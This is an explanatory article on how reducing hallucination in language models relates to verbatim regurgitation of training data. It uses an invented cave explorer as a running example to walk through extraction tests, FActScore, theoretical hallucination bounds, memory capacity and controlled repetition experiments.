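# The tension between reducing hallucination and increasing verbatim regurgitation of training data in language models

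## What hallucination and regurgitation are, and how each is measured

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far, then chooses one and repeats the process. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which companies train on huge collections of books, articles and web pages.

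Language models hallucinate when they state falsehoods as fluently as truths, and regurgitate when they repeat passages of their training text word for word. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) describes how lawyers were fined $5,000 for submitting research that cited nonexistent cases. In December 2023, The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft over regurgitation. Its 127-page exhibit, according to Stanford AI Lab, showed GPT-4 reproducing large parts of the newspaper's articles when given their opening sentences.

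How far hallucination and regurgitation trade off against each other depends a good deal on what counts as error and what counts as copying. In a simple trade-off, a model that sticks closer to its training text would invent less, and a model that its developers have stopped from repeating that text would make more up.

### How one training signal teaches both wording and facts

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, put 50 tokens at about 25 words in the data they studied. Suppose the training text includes a biography of an invented cave explorer, and in it this sentence:

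> Ilse Marwick repaired church clocks for eleven years before she set foot in a cave.

During training the model receives the words up to some point, say "Ilse Marwick repaired church", and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The token that really came next is "clocks". The training procedure computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to "clocks": a probability of 0.02 costs 3.9, and a probability of 0.5 costs 0.7. It then shifts the model's internal numbers, the weights, slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. For a text of *n* tokens the total penalty is

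$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

This sum does not distinguish facts from style. "Clocks" carries a fact about Marwick and "set foot in" is the biographer's phrasing, but the sum penalizes a poor guess at either in the same way.

Other training documents can help a model learn a fact separately from any one wording of it. If an obituary and a magazine profile also mention the clocks, each in its own words, then a stored link between Marwick and clocks helps to predict all three documents, while the stored phrase "set foot in a cave" helps with only one. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the distinction with the capital of France. A model has memorized that the capital is Paris, in the sense that this is a specific piece of information, but the knowledge does not depend on any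 particular training sentence. Researchers have since run controlled experiments to compare how much repetition a model needs to learn a fact and to memorize a text.

### Four answers to one question

Someone now asks the trained model what Ilse Marwick did before she explored caves. Here are four things it might answer.

| Answer | Kind | Copied? | False? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She mended church clocks before she took up caving. | Correct paraphrase | No | No |
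| Ilse Marwick repaired church clocks for eleven years before she set foot in a cave. | Word-for-word copy | Yes | No |
| She mended ships' compasses before she took up caving. | Fabricated detail | No | Yes |
| I don't know. | Refusal | No | No |

Factual recall means stating a fact learned in training, in any wording, so the paraphrase and the copy both count as recall.

The answer about compasses is a hallucination, a plausible statement that is false or that the model's sources do not support. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, also describe hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. Researchers often use the term more loosely. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited the text-based papers with "hallucination" in their titles at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined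 it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should keep hallucination separate from expressed uncertainty, and four had done so in their own work. The distinction matters here because a study that counts "I don't know" as an error will report more hallucination when a model has only become more cautious.

Whether a statement is false also depends on what it is checked against. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, want every evaluation to specify its reference "world", such as a knowledge base or a document the model has to summarize. If the biographer was wrong and Marwick repaired church organs, the word-for-word copy matches the training text but is false about Marwick, so a single answer can be both a regurgitation and a hallucination.

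### What the model stores and what it puts out

Verbatim memorization means that a model can reproduce part of its training text word for word. Regurgitation occurs when that text appears in an answer. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, call memorization a back-end phenomenon and regurgitation a front-end one, and reserve "extraction" for cases where a user deliberately tries to get the copy. A model can memorize the Marwick sentence and still answer with the paraphrase every time. Its developer can also filter its output, which stops the regurgitation but leaves the memorized text in the model.

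The distinction matters legally. OpenAI replied to the Times that such prompts were misuse and not typical of its users, which implies that the copying happens when someone prompts the model. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that it happens during training, because the model has either memorized the article or not before anyone types a prompt. They leave open whether this copying is infringement.

A model can also store facts that it fails to produce when asked. When a model gives a wrong answer, Kim and colleagues propose asking the same question in about ten other wordings, without adding hints. If any version gets the right answer, the model had usable knowledge and misapplied it. If every version gets a confident wrong answer, the knowledge is probably missing or inaccessible. So the answer about ships' compasses does not prove that the information about clocks is missing from the model's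 weights.

### Why copying and fabrication are not opposites

Two of the four answers, the paraphrase and the refusal, neither copy nor fabricate, so reducing one fault does not logically require increasing the other. Kalai and colleagues describe two extreme models that never make an error: one always outputs "I don't know", and the other only reproduces text from an error-free training set. Regurgitation can therefore prevent hallucination, as can refusing to answer. But neither model does well at the training objective, which is to match the whole distribution of language, and neither would be much use to someone with a new question. Most users want the paraphrase, which requires the model to have the fact available independently of the biographer's sentence.

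A correct copy can still do harm. An exact copy of a chapter of the biography may be accurate and still compete with the book. When the information is private, a paraphrase can do as much harm as an exact copy. Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024), in *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*, give the example of a training sentence that contains a man's name and phone number. If a model later uses the name and number in a new sentence, it discloses the number without copying the original passage.

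### The extraction test

Researchers usually measure verbatim memorization by giving a model the first part of a passage from its training data and checking whether it continues with the original words. Merullo and colleagues use a 64-token prefix and a 48-token continuation, very roughly 32 and 24 words. The model generates the continuation by greedy decoding, which means it picks the most probable token at each step.

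The Marwick sentence has only 15 words, so the test would also use the text around it. The prompt would be the 64 tokens before the sentence, and the target would be the sentence plus the start of the next one. Suppose the model reproduces the 48-token target except that it writes "mended" for "repaired", and that each of these words is one token. The passage fails under exact scoring, which requires all 48 tokens to match. Merullo and colleagues also report a looser score, which accepts a continuation if the number of edits needed to turn it into the original is at most a quarter of its length. This passage needs one edit and would pass, as would one that needed 12.

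The choice of score can change the result considerably. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues argue that exact matching is too narrow. Their near-match criterion can double the measured amount of memorization, according to Satvaty and colleagues. Prefix and continuation lengths also vary between studies, as *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) notes, so rates from different papers are seldom directly comparable.

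Failing to extract a passage is weak evidence that a model has not memorized it. Carlini and colleagues, working with a sample deliberately heavy in repeated text, extracted 33% of sequences from a model with six billion weights when they supplied 50 tokens of context, and 65% when they supplied 450. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, can also miss memorized text. Suppose a model is almost certain of 47 of a passage's 48 tokens, but at the remaining position gives the original word a probability of 0.40 and a rival 0.45. Greedy decoding would always pick the rival, but a chatbot that draws tokens at random according to their probabilities would produce the original passage in about four tries out of ten. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) therefore recommends scoring the probability of the whole passage, which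 should miss less.

Probabilities also show that a model can memorize much more text than a user could extract. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured the probability of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B generating each passage of *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in its training data, and compared the results with those for a later book by the same author that the model cannot have seen. Passages covering 68.5% of the novel were more probable than anything in the later book's own prose, which is good evidence that the model had memorized them. Passages covering 12.3% of the novel would almost certainly come out word for word within 100,000 attempts, but the rest of the memorized text is too improbable to extract in practice by repeated prompting.

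The test can also count text as memorized when it is merely easy to guess. Stanford AI Lab found that the model Pythia perfectly completed a line of medical abbreviations that occurred once in its training data. An earlier version of Pythia, saved before training had reached that line, completed it just as well. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) collects similar cases, including a numbered list of US presidents. Cooper and colleagues think some of this literature overstates the problem, because near-copies of the supposedly unseen text were in the training data. To correct for predictability, they run the same test on text from after the training cutoff. With 10-token continuations from Wikipedia, the open model OLMo 2 32B reproduced 7.54% of passages from its training data and 1.84% of newer passages, so about a quarter of the apparent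 copying was due to predictability. With 50-token continuations, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, which makes long continuations much safer evidence of memorization.

The extraction test does not measure whether a model's output is true. If a model fails to continue the Marwick passage verbatim, it may have paraphrased the passage, invented something or refused to answer, and the test records all three as the same negative result.

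### FactScore

FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced in a 2023 paper of the same name, is a common measure of hallucination in longer answers. They asked models for short biographies of 183 people. Human annotators split each biography into single-fact claims and checked every relevant claim against Wikipedia. A biography's score is the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports, so one with six supported claims out of ten scores 60%. A model's FActScore is its average score over all the requests it answered.

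The four short answers can be scored with FactScore, using the true biography of Marwick as the reference. The paraphrase makes two claims, that she mended church clocks and that she did so before caving, and scores 100%. The answer about compasses has the order right and the trade wrong, so it scores 50%. The refusal makes no claims, so it is left out of the average. The word-for-word copy also scores 100%. Min and colleagues observe that a search-based system could get a perfect score by copying the right Wikipedia page. FactScore alone therefore can't show whether a model has stopped making things up because it has started reciting its training data.

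The score also leaves out refusals, so a model can raise it by answering less often, or by saying less when it does answer. A biography with three safe claims, all correct, scores higher than one with 40 claims of which 36 are correct, though the longer one tells the reader far more. Among the 2023 systems, ChatGPT declined about 14% of the requests and the older InstructGPT almost none. Min and colleagues advise reporting the refusal rate and the average number of claims alongside the score, which is good advice for any study of abstention.

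FactScore also gives every claim equal weight, so a wrong middle name lowers the score as much as an invented criminal conviction. Unsupported claims are not always false. Of 30 that Min and colleagues examined from the search engine Perplexity, five were matters of opinion, often copied from Wikipedia, and three were annotators' mistakes. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the team built an automatic version in which a language model looks up and judges each claim. Its best variants came within two percentage points of the human scores overall but were less reliable on individual claims.

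### The two questions

The first question is whether better recall brings more copying. A model trained until it reliably knows about the church clocks might also memorize the biographer's sentence. The second is whether measures against copying bring more fabrication. If developers remove the sentence from the model, or keep the model from learning it, the model might answer with compasses instead of clocks. Answering either question requires measuring both copying and accuracy on the same model, before and after the change. Many studies measure only one, so any conclusion about the other is an inference.

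## Why rare facts lead to hallucination

Training a model on perfectly accurate text does not stop it from producing falsehoods. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* for facts that they call arbitrary, meaning that nobody could work them out from other facts. What a named person ate for lunch last Tuesday is arbitrary. That 17 is less than 252,395 is not, because a model can learn the rule. For arbitrary facts, the theorem puts a floor under the rate of fabrication:

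$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\gtrsim\; \text{monofact rate} - \text{miscalibration}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of the model's statements that are false. The monofact rate is the share of training observations that state a fact found nowhere else in the training data. Miscalibration is how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies of real text.

Suppose the training data contain 10,000 statements about who ate what for lunch, and 2,000 of them report a lunch that no other statement mentions. The monofact rate is then 0.20. If miscalibration is 0.05, at least about 15% (0.20 − 0.05) of the lunches the model describes should be false.

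The falsehoods come from lunches that the training data never mention, so the floor would still be 15% even if the model reproduced all 2,000 rare lunches correctly.

### Where the floor comes from

The monofact rate estimates how often the next true statement would report something new. I. J. Good published this estimator in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. If you pick one of the 10,000 statements at random and look for the same lunch among the other 9,999, you will fail only if you picked one of the 2,000 that occur once, which happens 20% of the time. The next statement from the same source should therefore also report something new about 20% of the time.

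Calibration turns that estimate into a hallucination rate. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. For a language model, Kalai and Vempala sort statements into groups according to how probable the model is to generate them, then compare the model's probabilities with the average true frequency in each group:

$$\text{Mis}(g,p) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{B}\sum_{y \in B}\left|\frac{p(B)}{|B|} - g(y)\right|$$

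Here *g(y)* is the probability that the model generates statement *y*, *p(B)* is the total frequency of group *B* in real text, and |*B*| is the number of statements in the group. A calibrated model has to give unseen lunches about 20% of its probability in total, since about 20% of real statements concern them. But the training data gives no way to tell the true unseen lunches from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

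A model can avoid the floor on hallucination by never generating a fact it has not seen. It then gives unseen lunches no probability, so its miscalibration rises to about 0.20 and the floor drops to zero. It could do this by regurgitating an error-free training set or by restating the same facts in new words. To show that the floor can't be much higher, Kalai and Vempala construct a calibrated model that gives most of its probability to the facts it has seen and spreads the rest over unseen statements. This model hallucinates no more often than the monofact rate, and it picks a document to express each fact without regard to how the training text worded it. The theorem is about facts, not verbatim memorization, so it gives no reason to think that avoiding hallucination requires copying.

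### The assumptions behind the theorem

The full inequality has two further terms. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{monofact rate} - \text{Mis} - \frac{3e^{-s}}{\delta} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}$$

where *n* is the number of training statements and *e*<sup>−*s*</sup> is an upper limit on the ratio of true statements to false ones. For 10,000 lunches and 99% confidence, the last term is about 0.06, which lowers the guaranteed floor from 15% to about 9%. With a million statements it is only 0.006. The other term is negligible when false statements outnumber true ones by millions to one, as with lunches. It is ruinous for birthdays, where each true date has only 364 false rivals: at 99% confidence it comes to 300/364, or 0.82, and the guarantee is empty.

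Kalai and Vempala also assume that every unseen statement is about equally likely to be true. This fails if, for example, most people eat the same lunch every day, because a model can learn the habit and guess well. Kalai and Vempala relax the assumption but still need one about how probable the unseen statements are. Without it, the error term grows with the training set and, as *Innovation* (2026) points out, the bound eventually becomes vacuous.

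The setting is also artificial in that the training text has no errors, the world does not change, and each document contains at most one fact. The model generates text without a prompt and does not abstain. Kalai and Vempala remark that models seldom interrupt their output to admit ignorance because such interruptions are rare in training text. They acknowledge that with real text, where documents contain many facts, the minimum hallucination rate might fall below their lower bound.

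The theorem applies to a pretrained model, before its developers adjust it for use as a chatbot. That later training can reduce hallucination while worsening calibration, and OpenAI found that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after it. The theorem also doesn't explain every familiar hallucination. Most books and articles appear several times in a large training set, on publishers' pages and in other people's references, so their monofact rate should be low. Kalai and Vempala suspect that models invent references for other reasons, such as limited capacity to store so many titles.

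Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on bigram models, simple programs that choose each item based only on the one before. They trained each model on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, hallucination rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, so a slope of one half is compatible with the bound. The exact relationship varied so much between kinds of model that they recommend using the bound only as a qualitative guide. They also lowered hallucination by repeating some training examples, which is relevant to deduplication.

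### Generating is at least as hard as checking

Kalai and colleagues generalized the result in 2025 by comparing the task of generating valid statements with the task of judging whether a statement is valid. Their test for the second task is half valid statements drawn from real text and half errors drawn at random. They use the language model for this task by classifying a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors.

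Suppose this judge accepts a tenth of all possible errors. The model gives each of those more than 1/|*E*|, so together they make up at least a tenth of what it generates. Suppose the judge also rejects valid statements that account for a fifth of real text. A calibrated model must then generate low-probability statements about a fifth of the time, and since valid statements are comparatively few, nearly all of these are errors too. The model therefore errs about 30% of the time. The judge's own error rate is 15%, because each kind of statement makes up half of the test. In general,

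$$\text{generation error} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \text{calibration gap}$$

where |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The calibration gap compares the model with real text at the single threshold 1/|*E*|, which is a weaker requirement than the calibration in the 2023 theorem. Kalai and colleagues show that ordinary pretraining tends to make the gap small: if it were large, simply rescaling the model's probabilities would lower the training penalty.

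The 2023 result follows as a special case, because nobody can judge an arbitrary fact without having seen it. The new version covers prompts, as well as training data in which some answers are "I don't know". If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The correction that made the older bound useless for birthdays is now 2/364, or about half a percentage point. A separate correction, for sample size, is much larger than before. It cancels the whole bound at 10,000 examples but falls to about half a percentage point at a billion.

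A model can avoid hallucinating by answering "I don't know." If it does this far more often than the phrase appears in its training text, it is no longer calibrated, so the lower bound on hallucination does not apply to it. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for pretrained models, and they attribute its persistence in finished chatbots largely to scoring rules that reward guessing.

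### Facts a model has seen but cannot store

A model can also fail on a fact that was in its training data, because its weights can hold only a limited amount of information. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026) derive a limit for this case in *The Cost of Compression*. They imagine *N* possible questions, each randomly assigned one of *K* possible answers. A learner sees the answers to *M* of the questions and has *B* bits of memory to store them.

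Singling out one answer among *K* takes log₂ *K* bits, so the learner can store everything perfectly only if it has at least that many bits per fact, that is, if *B*/*M* ≥ log₂ *K*. Below that level it must get some of the seen facts wrong. If *c* = *M*/*N* is the share of questions whose answers it has seen, then

$$\text{total error} \;\ge\; c\,\delta^{\star}(B/M) + (1-c)\,\frac{K-1}{K}$$

The function δ*, known from the mathematics of data compression, gives the smallest possible error on seen facts for a given number of bits per fact. The second part of the sum is the error from guessing at unseen facts.

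With ten possible answers, each fact needs 3.32 bits, so a memory of 160 bits holds about 48 facts. Wang and colleagues calculate what happens to a learner with that memory and 5,000 possible questions:

| Facts seen | Bits per fact | Minimum error on seen facts | Minimum error on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.20 | 1.1% | 89.1% |
| 500 | 0.32 | 65.3% | 87.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.08 | 78.7% | 85.5% |

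Training on more facts improves the overall score slightly but makes recall of any particular seen fact much worse. The learner still does better by spreading its memory over all the facts it has seen than by keeping 48 intact and guessing the rest. With 500 facts seen, the best way of spreading the memory gives an error of 65% on them, compared with 81% for keeping only 48.

These figures make the learner look better than it is, because they count the memory needed to store answers but not the memory needed to record which questions they belong to. Recording which 50 of the 5,000 questions it has seen would take about 400 bits, more than its whole memory. But real facts are rarely random, and the same memory goes further if one stored fact settles ten related questions.

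Wang and colleagues tested for the predicted pattern in real models by training LoRA adapters, which are small add-on sets of weights, on invented facts. Errors on the trained facts rose as the number of facts grew, but larger adapters could learn more facts before this happened. Reworded questions started to fail earlier than direct ones, so a model with limited memory may recall a fact only when asked in certain ways. The study measured answers, not copying, and adapter size is only a rough proxy for *B*.

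### How many bits a parameter holds

Applying such a limit to a real model requires knowing how much its parameters, or weights, can store. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models of up to about seven million parameters on random strings. These strings contain no pattern to learn, so anything a model retains must be memorization. They found a limit of about 3.5 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision and 3.8 at 32-bit. According to *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier found about 2 bits per parameter for invented facts that appeared 1,000 times in training, and only 1 bit for facts that appeared 100 times.

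Newer measurements range from about 0.8 to 3.3 bits per parameter. *Linger and Lose* (2026) applied a method like that of Morris and colleagues to facts about individuals and found 3.0 to 3.3 bits for models of 10 and 25 million parameters, and 2.5 to 2.7 for one of 50 million. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports a lower bound of 2.0 bits per adapter parameter on random sequences. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 for small models that memorized random labels. These differences probably come more from what the models had to store and how long they trained than from any real change in capacity.

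Morris and colleagues mention a model with eight billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it would hold about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens. This rough estimate assumes that a figure from tiny models also applies to one a thousand times larger. A model of this kind can memorize only a small part of its training text word for word.

Storing exact wording also takes much more capacity than storing a fact. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates that an institution's founding year takes about 9 bits if the plausible range is 500 years. If a model that has never seen a 50-token passage would give each token a probability of one in eight on average, storing the exact passage takes another 150 bits. A model that used less of its capacity for exact wording could in principle store more facts, which would reduce both copying and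 fabrication. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and none of these capacity studies tested it.

When the models in *Linger and Lose* had very low-precision weights, their knowledge of individuals collapsed, but their knowledge of the template shared by all the texts survived. Such a model can produce a well-formed biography with the wrong details. Retaining the shared template does not amount to memorizing any one text.

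### Whether accurate learning requires memorizing examples

Some theorems appear to show that accurate models have to memorize. Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) starts from the observation that real data have a long tail of rare types, each with very few examples. If a type appears only once in training, the learner has no way to distinguish a useless oddity from the only example relevant to later cases. Ignoring all such examples lowers accuracy on rare types, so a learner close to the best possible accuracy has to memorize them.

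Feldman's definition of memorizing is narrow, however. A learner memorizes an example's label if it gives that label after training on the example but would be unlikely to give it otherwise. A model trained on a single biography of Ilse Marwick, the invented cave explorer, can meet this definition by answering "church clocks" when asked about her earlier trade, without reproducing the biographer's sentence.

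*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) proves that for some tasks, every sufficiently accurate learner must encode nearly all the information in many of its training examples, including information that turns out to be irrelevant. This holds for any training algorithm and any type of model. In one of these tasks, the learner predicts the next symbol of a string, which is close to what language models do. If it has seen only one example of a type and could be asked about any position in the string, it has to store the whole string.

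That comes much closer to verbatim memorization, but the conclusion holds only if the learner cannot tell which parts of a lone example will matter. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) likewise finds memorization necessary in high-dimensional settings with a single relevant example. A language model, by contrast, can learn from millions of other biographies that a person's trade tends to come up again and that a phrase such as "set foot in a cave" does not. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) also questions whether these theoretical settings resemble typical datasets.

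The training objective also matters. Storing a rare document's wording helps a model predict its exact next word, which is what pretraining rewards, but answering questions requires only the facts. Even where Brown and colleagues show that a model must encode an example, they do not show that an ordinary prompt would elicit it. The proofs therefore make a good case that models need to store rare facts, but a much weaker case that they need to store rare sentences.

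### Accuracy on rare facts in real models

Kandpal and colleagues reported in 2023 that models answer questions less accurately when few training documents mention the subject. Similarly, *Anchored Decoding* (2026) reports that short biographies written by Llama 3.1 70B had lower FactScores for rarely mentioned people than for well-known ones.

*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) tests whether accuracy depends on how often the training data mentions a subject or how often it uses a particular name for that subject. The study put the same questions to 13 models under different names for the same subject. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but called him an actor when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. In a preliminary test on the same model, changing the name changed whether the answer was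 correct in 23.7% of pairs. Yet a subject's total frequency under all names often helped to predict accuracy beyond the frequency of the name in the question. The other names should make no difference if models stored each name's facts separately, so facts seem to be only partly tied to the wording in which models learned them.

Larger models can recall rarer facts. Across 93 open models, Li found that each tenfold increase in parameters raised accuracy by about 16 percentage points on a test of increasingly obscure facts. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer ones did no better than older ones of the same size, which fits the idea that storing facts takes up model capacity and that better training methods cannot reduce the amount needed. However, Li's test scores refusals the same as wrong answers, so it measures recall, not hallucination. He also sorted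 most questions into difficulty levels by checking which of six reference models could answer them, so the fall in accuracy from one level to the next is partly a result of the sorting.

Yet capacity may no longer be the main obstacle for fairly well-documented facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could supply 2,150 facts from Wikipedia when given the original text leading up to each one. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro supplied 95–98% of them. When asked ordinary questions about the same facts, from either direction and without reasoning first, they failed on roughly a quarter to a third. Given the original text, Gemini 3 Pro did only 5 points better on facts from popular pages than on facts from rare ones (99.5% against 94.5%). When it was asked questions about the facts it could supply that way, the gap was 21 points (84.6% against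 63.3%). Letting the model reason before answering recovered many of the facts it had missed, especially the rare ones.

The test with the original text resembles an extraction test, except that the model has to supply only the fact and need not match the wording. Models seem to recall rare facts more easily when given the text they learned them from than when asked a new question. Rewording the question made no significant difference in this study, but reversing it often did, so recall depends more on context and direction than on exact phrasing. Wikipedia's subjects are also relatively prominent. Some of the hardest questions in Li's test were about computer scientists with 10 to 50 citations, and even an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name a researcher's field and one real piece of their work.

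## How much repetition it takes to learn a fact and to copy a text

Suppose a training set contains many copies of the biography of Ilse Marwick. The number of copies a model needs to reliably state her trade may differ from the number it needs to recite the sentence about church clocks. If it learns the fact first, a developer could aim for the range in between, where the model can state her trade but cannot recite the sentence. Researchers have measured fairly well how many exposures recitation takes. They have measured how many it takes to learn a fact less often, and have seldom measured both in the same model.

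### Copying grows with model size, repetition and prompt length

In their 2022 study, Carlini and colleagues tested four open models of the GPT-Neo family, with 125 million to six billion weights. They gave each model the start of passages from the Pile, the 825-gigabyte text collection it had trained on, and checked whether it reproduced the next 50 tokens. The share of passages that a model reproduced rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the model's size, of the number of times the passage occurred in the training data, and of the prompt's length, so each tenfold increase in one of these added about the same number of percentage points. A tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points.

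Larger models are also better at predicting text they haven't memorized, so Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, so most of GPT-Neo's copying came from memory. To study repetition, they compared groups of 1,000 passages that differed in how often the passages occurred, from two to about 900 times. The models did reproduce passages that occurred only a few times, but rarely. The largest model had memorized at least 1% of the Pile as a whole, which is less repetitive than their sample.

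Passages that appear hundreds of times on the web may also be unusually simple. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole et al., 2025) points out that this makes it hard to tell whether a model memorized a sentence because it was simple or because it was repeated. To find out, researchers have to control how often the model sees each text.

### What a single exposure does

In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) continued training Pythia models from checkpoints saved partway through their original training. They trained from each checkpoint twice, once on the original data and once with new passages inserted at chosen intervals. The passages were 256 tokens long and came from web pages published after Pythia's training data cutoff. The researchers measured the longest stretch of a passage that the model could reproduce correctly from a prompt of up to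 64 tokens.

Seeing a passage once had little effect. The model with 6.9 billion weights could continue it for at most about 12 tokens, or six words, and that was shortly after seeing it. That run used batches of 128 examples per training step. The effect was weaker with larger batches, and Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024. Huang and colleagues therefore consider it extremely unlikely that a model of this size or smaller can memorize an arbitrary passage from one occurrence.

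Pythia still reproduced some passages that looked very rare. Of the passages it had memorized, 94% occurred at least once in every five million training examples, and Huang and colleagues read the other 6%. Just over half of these followed a template whose variable parts were usually in the prompt. About a fifth were slight variants of other texts, which exact matching failed to count. The rest continued a pattern, such as a number sequence, or strung together common phrases.

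Better models copied more after the same number of exposures, even when they were no larger. A version of Pythia saved after 80,000 training steps memorized longer stretches than same-size versions saved after 1,000 or 10,000. The model with 2.8 billion weights memorized longer stretches after 20 exposures than the one with 160 million did after 40. Passages with their tokens shuffled were usually harder to memorize than the originals, which suggests that models partly reconstruct a text from their general knowledge of the language. These experiments did not test factual recall.

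Seeing a document once in training raises the probability that a model assigns to its text. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured this by repeating the last 50 billion tokens of training of a small open model, OLMo 2 1B. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one from each pair, chosen by coin flip. For documents that the model had not seen before and now saw once, the average log-probability per token rose by 0.022 more than for their partners. This difference makes each token about 2% more probable, and a 50-token passage about three times as probable.

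For research papers inserted up to 32 times, the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of exposures. At that rate, 32 exposures should roughly double the probability of each token. A token that started at one in eight would rise to about one in four. It would still be far from certain to be the model's first choice, and 50 tokens in a row would be even less likely to all be first choices. This may be why a model can be trained on a text many times without copying it, even though the text's probability keeps rising.

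### Hubble: the same texts at known doses

Hubble is a set of open models that Wei and colleagues trained from scratch to study memorization under controlled conditions. The eight main models have one or eight billion weights and trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. Half trained only on ordinary web text. The other half trained on the same text plus book and encyclopedia passages, invented biographies, and questions from standard tests, each inserted 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times at random. Together, these additions made up less than 0.1% of the training data.

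The effects of repetition appeared at different numbers of copies, depending on the test:

| Test | Copies at which the effect appears |
|---|---|
| Answering an inserted trivia question | 1 |
| Preferring the inserted wording of a sentence to a paraphrase | 4 |
| Giving an inserted Wikipedia passage a higher probability | 4 |
| Reproducing the next 100 tokens of that passage exactly | 16 |

The first and last rows are not a fair comparison, although they seem to show that between 1 and 16 copies the model learns facts without reciting text. Wei and colleagues inserted each trivia question together with its answer and later asked the question in the same form, so the model only had to continue a training text for a few words, which are easier to memorize than 100 tokens. Such learning can be closely tied to the form of the question. In another of the inserted tests, which asks what a pronoun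 refers to, training on more copies of the multiple-choice version made the model less accurate on the fill-in version.

The biographies provide a better test, because Wei and colleagues asked for the same details in several ways. Each biography gave an invented person's nationality, birthplace, date of birth, university, occupation, email address and a long identification code. When the prompt contained the biography up to the missing detail, the larger model trained on 100 billion tokens supplied it almost every time after only 16 copies. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt contained only the person's name. For example, the models could generate the identification code from the full preceding text but never from the name alone.

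Repeating one text seems to teach a model to continue that text before it teaches the model to recall the facts when asked. When Wei and colleagues replaced the identical copies with paraphrases, the larger model became better at choosing the right detail from the name alone, at least when there were many repetitions.

The size of the training set matters too. Models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized the inserted texts more weakly than those trained on 100 billion with the same number of copies. If only relative frequency mattered, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens would correspond to 2,400 copies in Llama 3's 15 trillion. The real number is probably lower, since Hubble's larger models memorized texts with fewer copies than its smaller ones.

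Wei and colleagues recommend diluting sensitive text in this way and placing it early in training. When they inserted the texts only during the first quarter of training, the finished model had forgotten them, and when they inserted them only during the last quarter, it memorized more than usual. In the OLMo experiment, however, timing made little difference by the end of the run. A developer who dilutes a text or moves it earlier should expect the model to lose some of the text's facts as well as its wording. Dilution weakened performance on nearly all of Hubble's tests, including factual ones, and Chang and colleagues found in 2024, according to *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), that models acquire invented facts a little at a time and then gradually lose them.

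### How many passes it takes to learn facts

Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, measured how often models get facts wrong that were in their training data. They trained models of up to 1.6 billion weights on a database in which every entry has a subject, a relation and an object, such as an album, "has track" and a song title. The smallest version of the database had about 6.5 million entries. The models then had to supply the object for a given subject and relation. Any object that the training data did not list for that pair counted as a hallucination.

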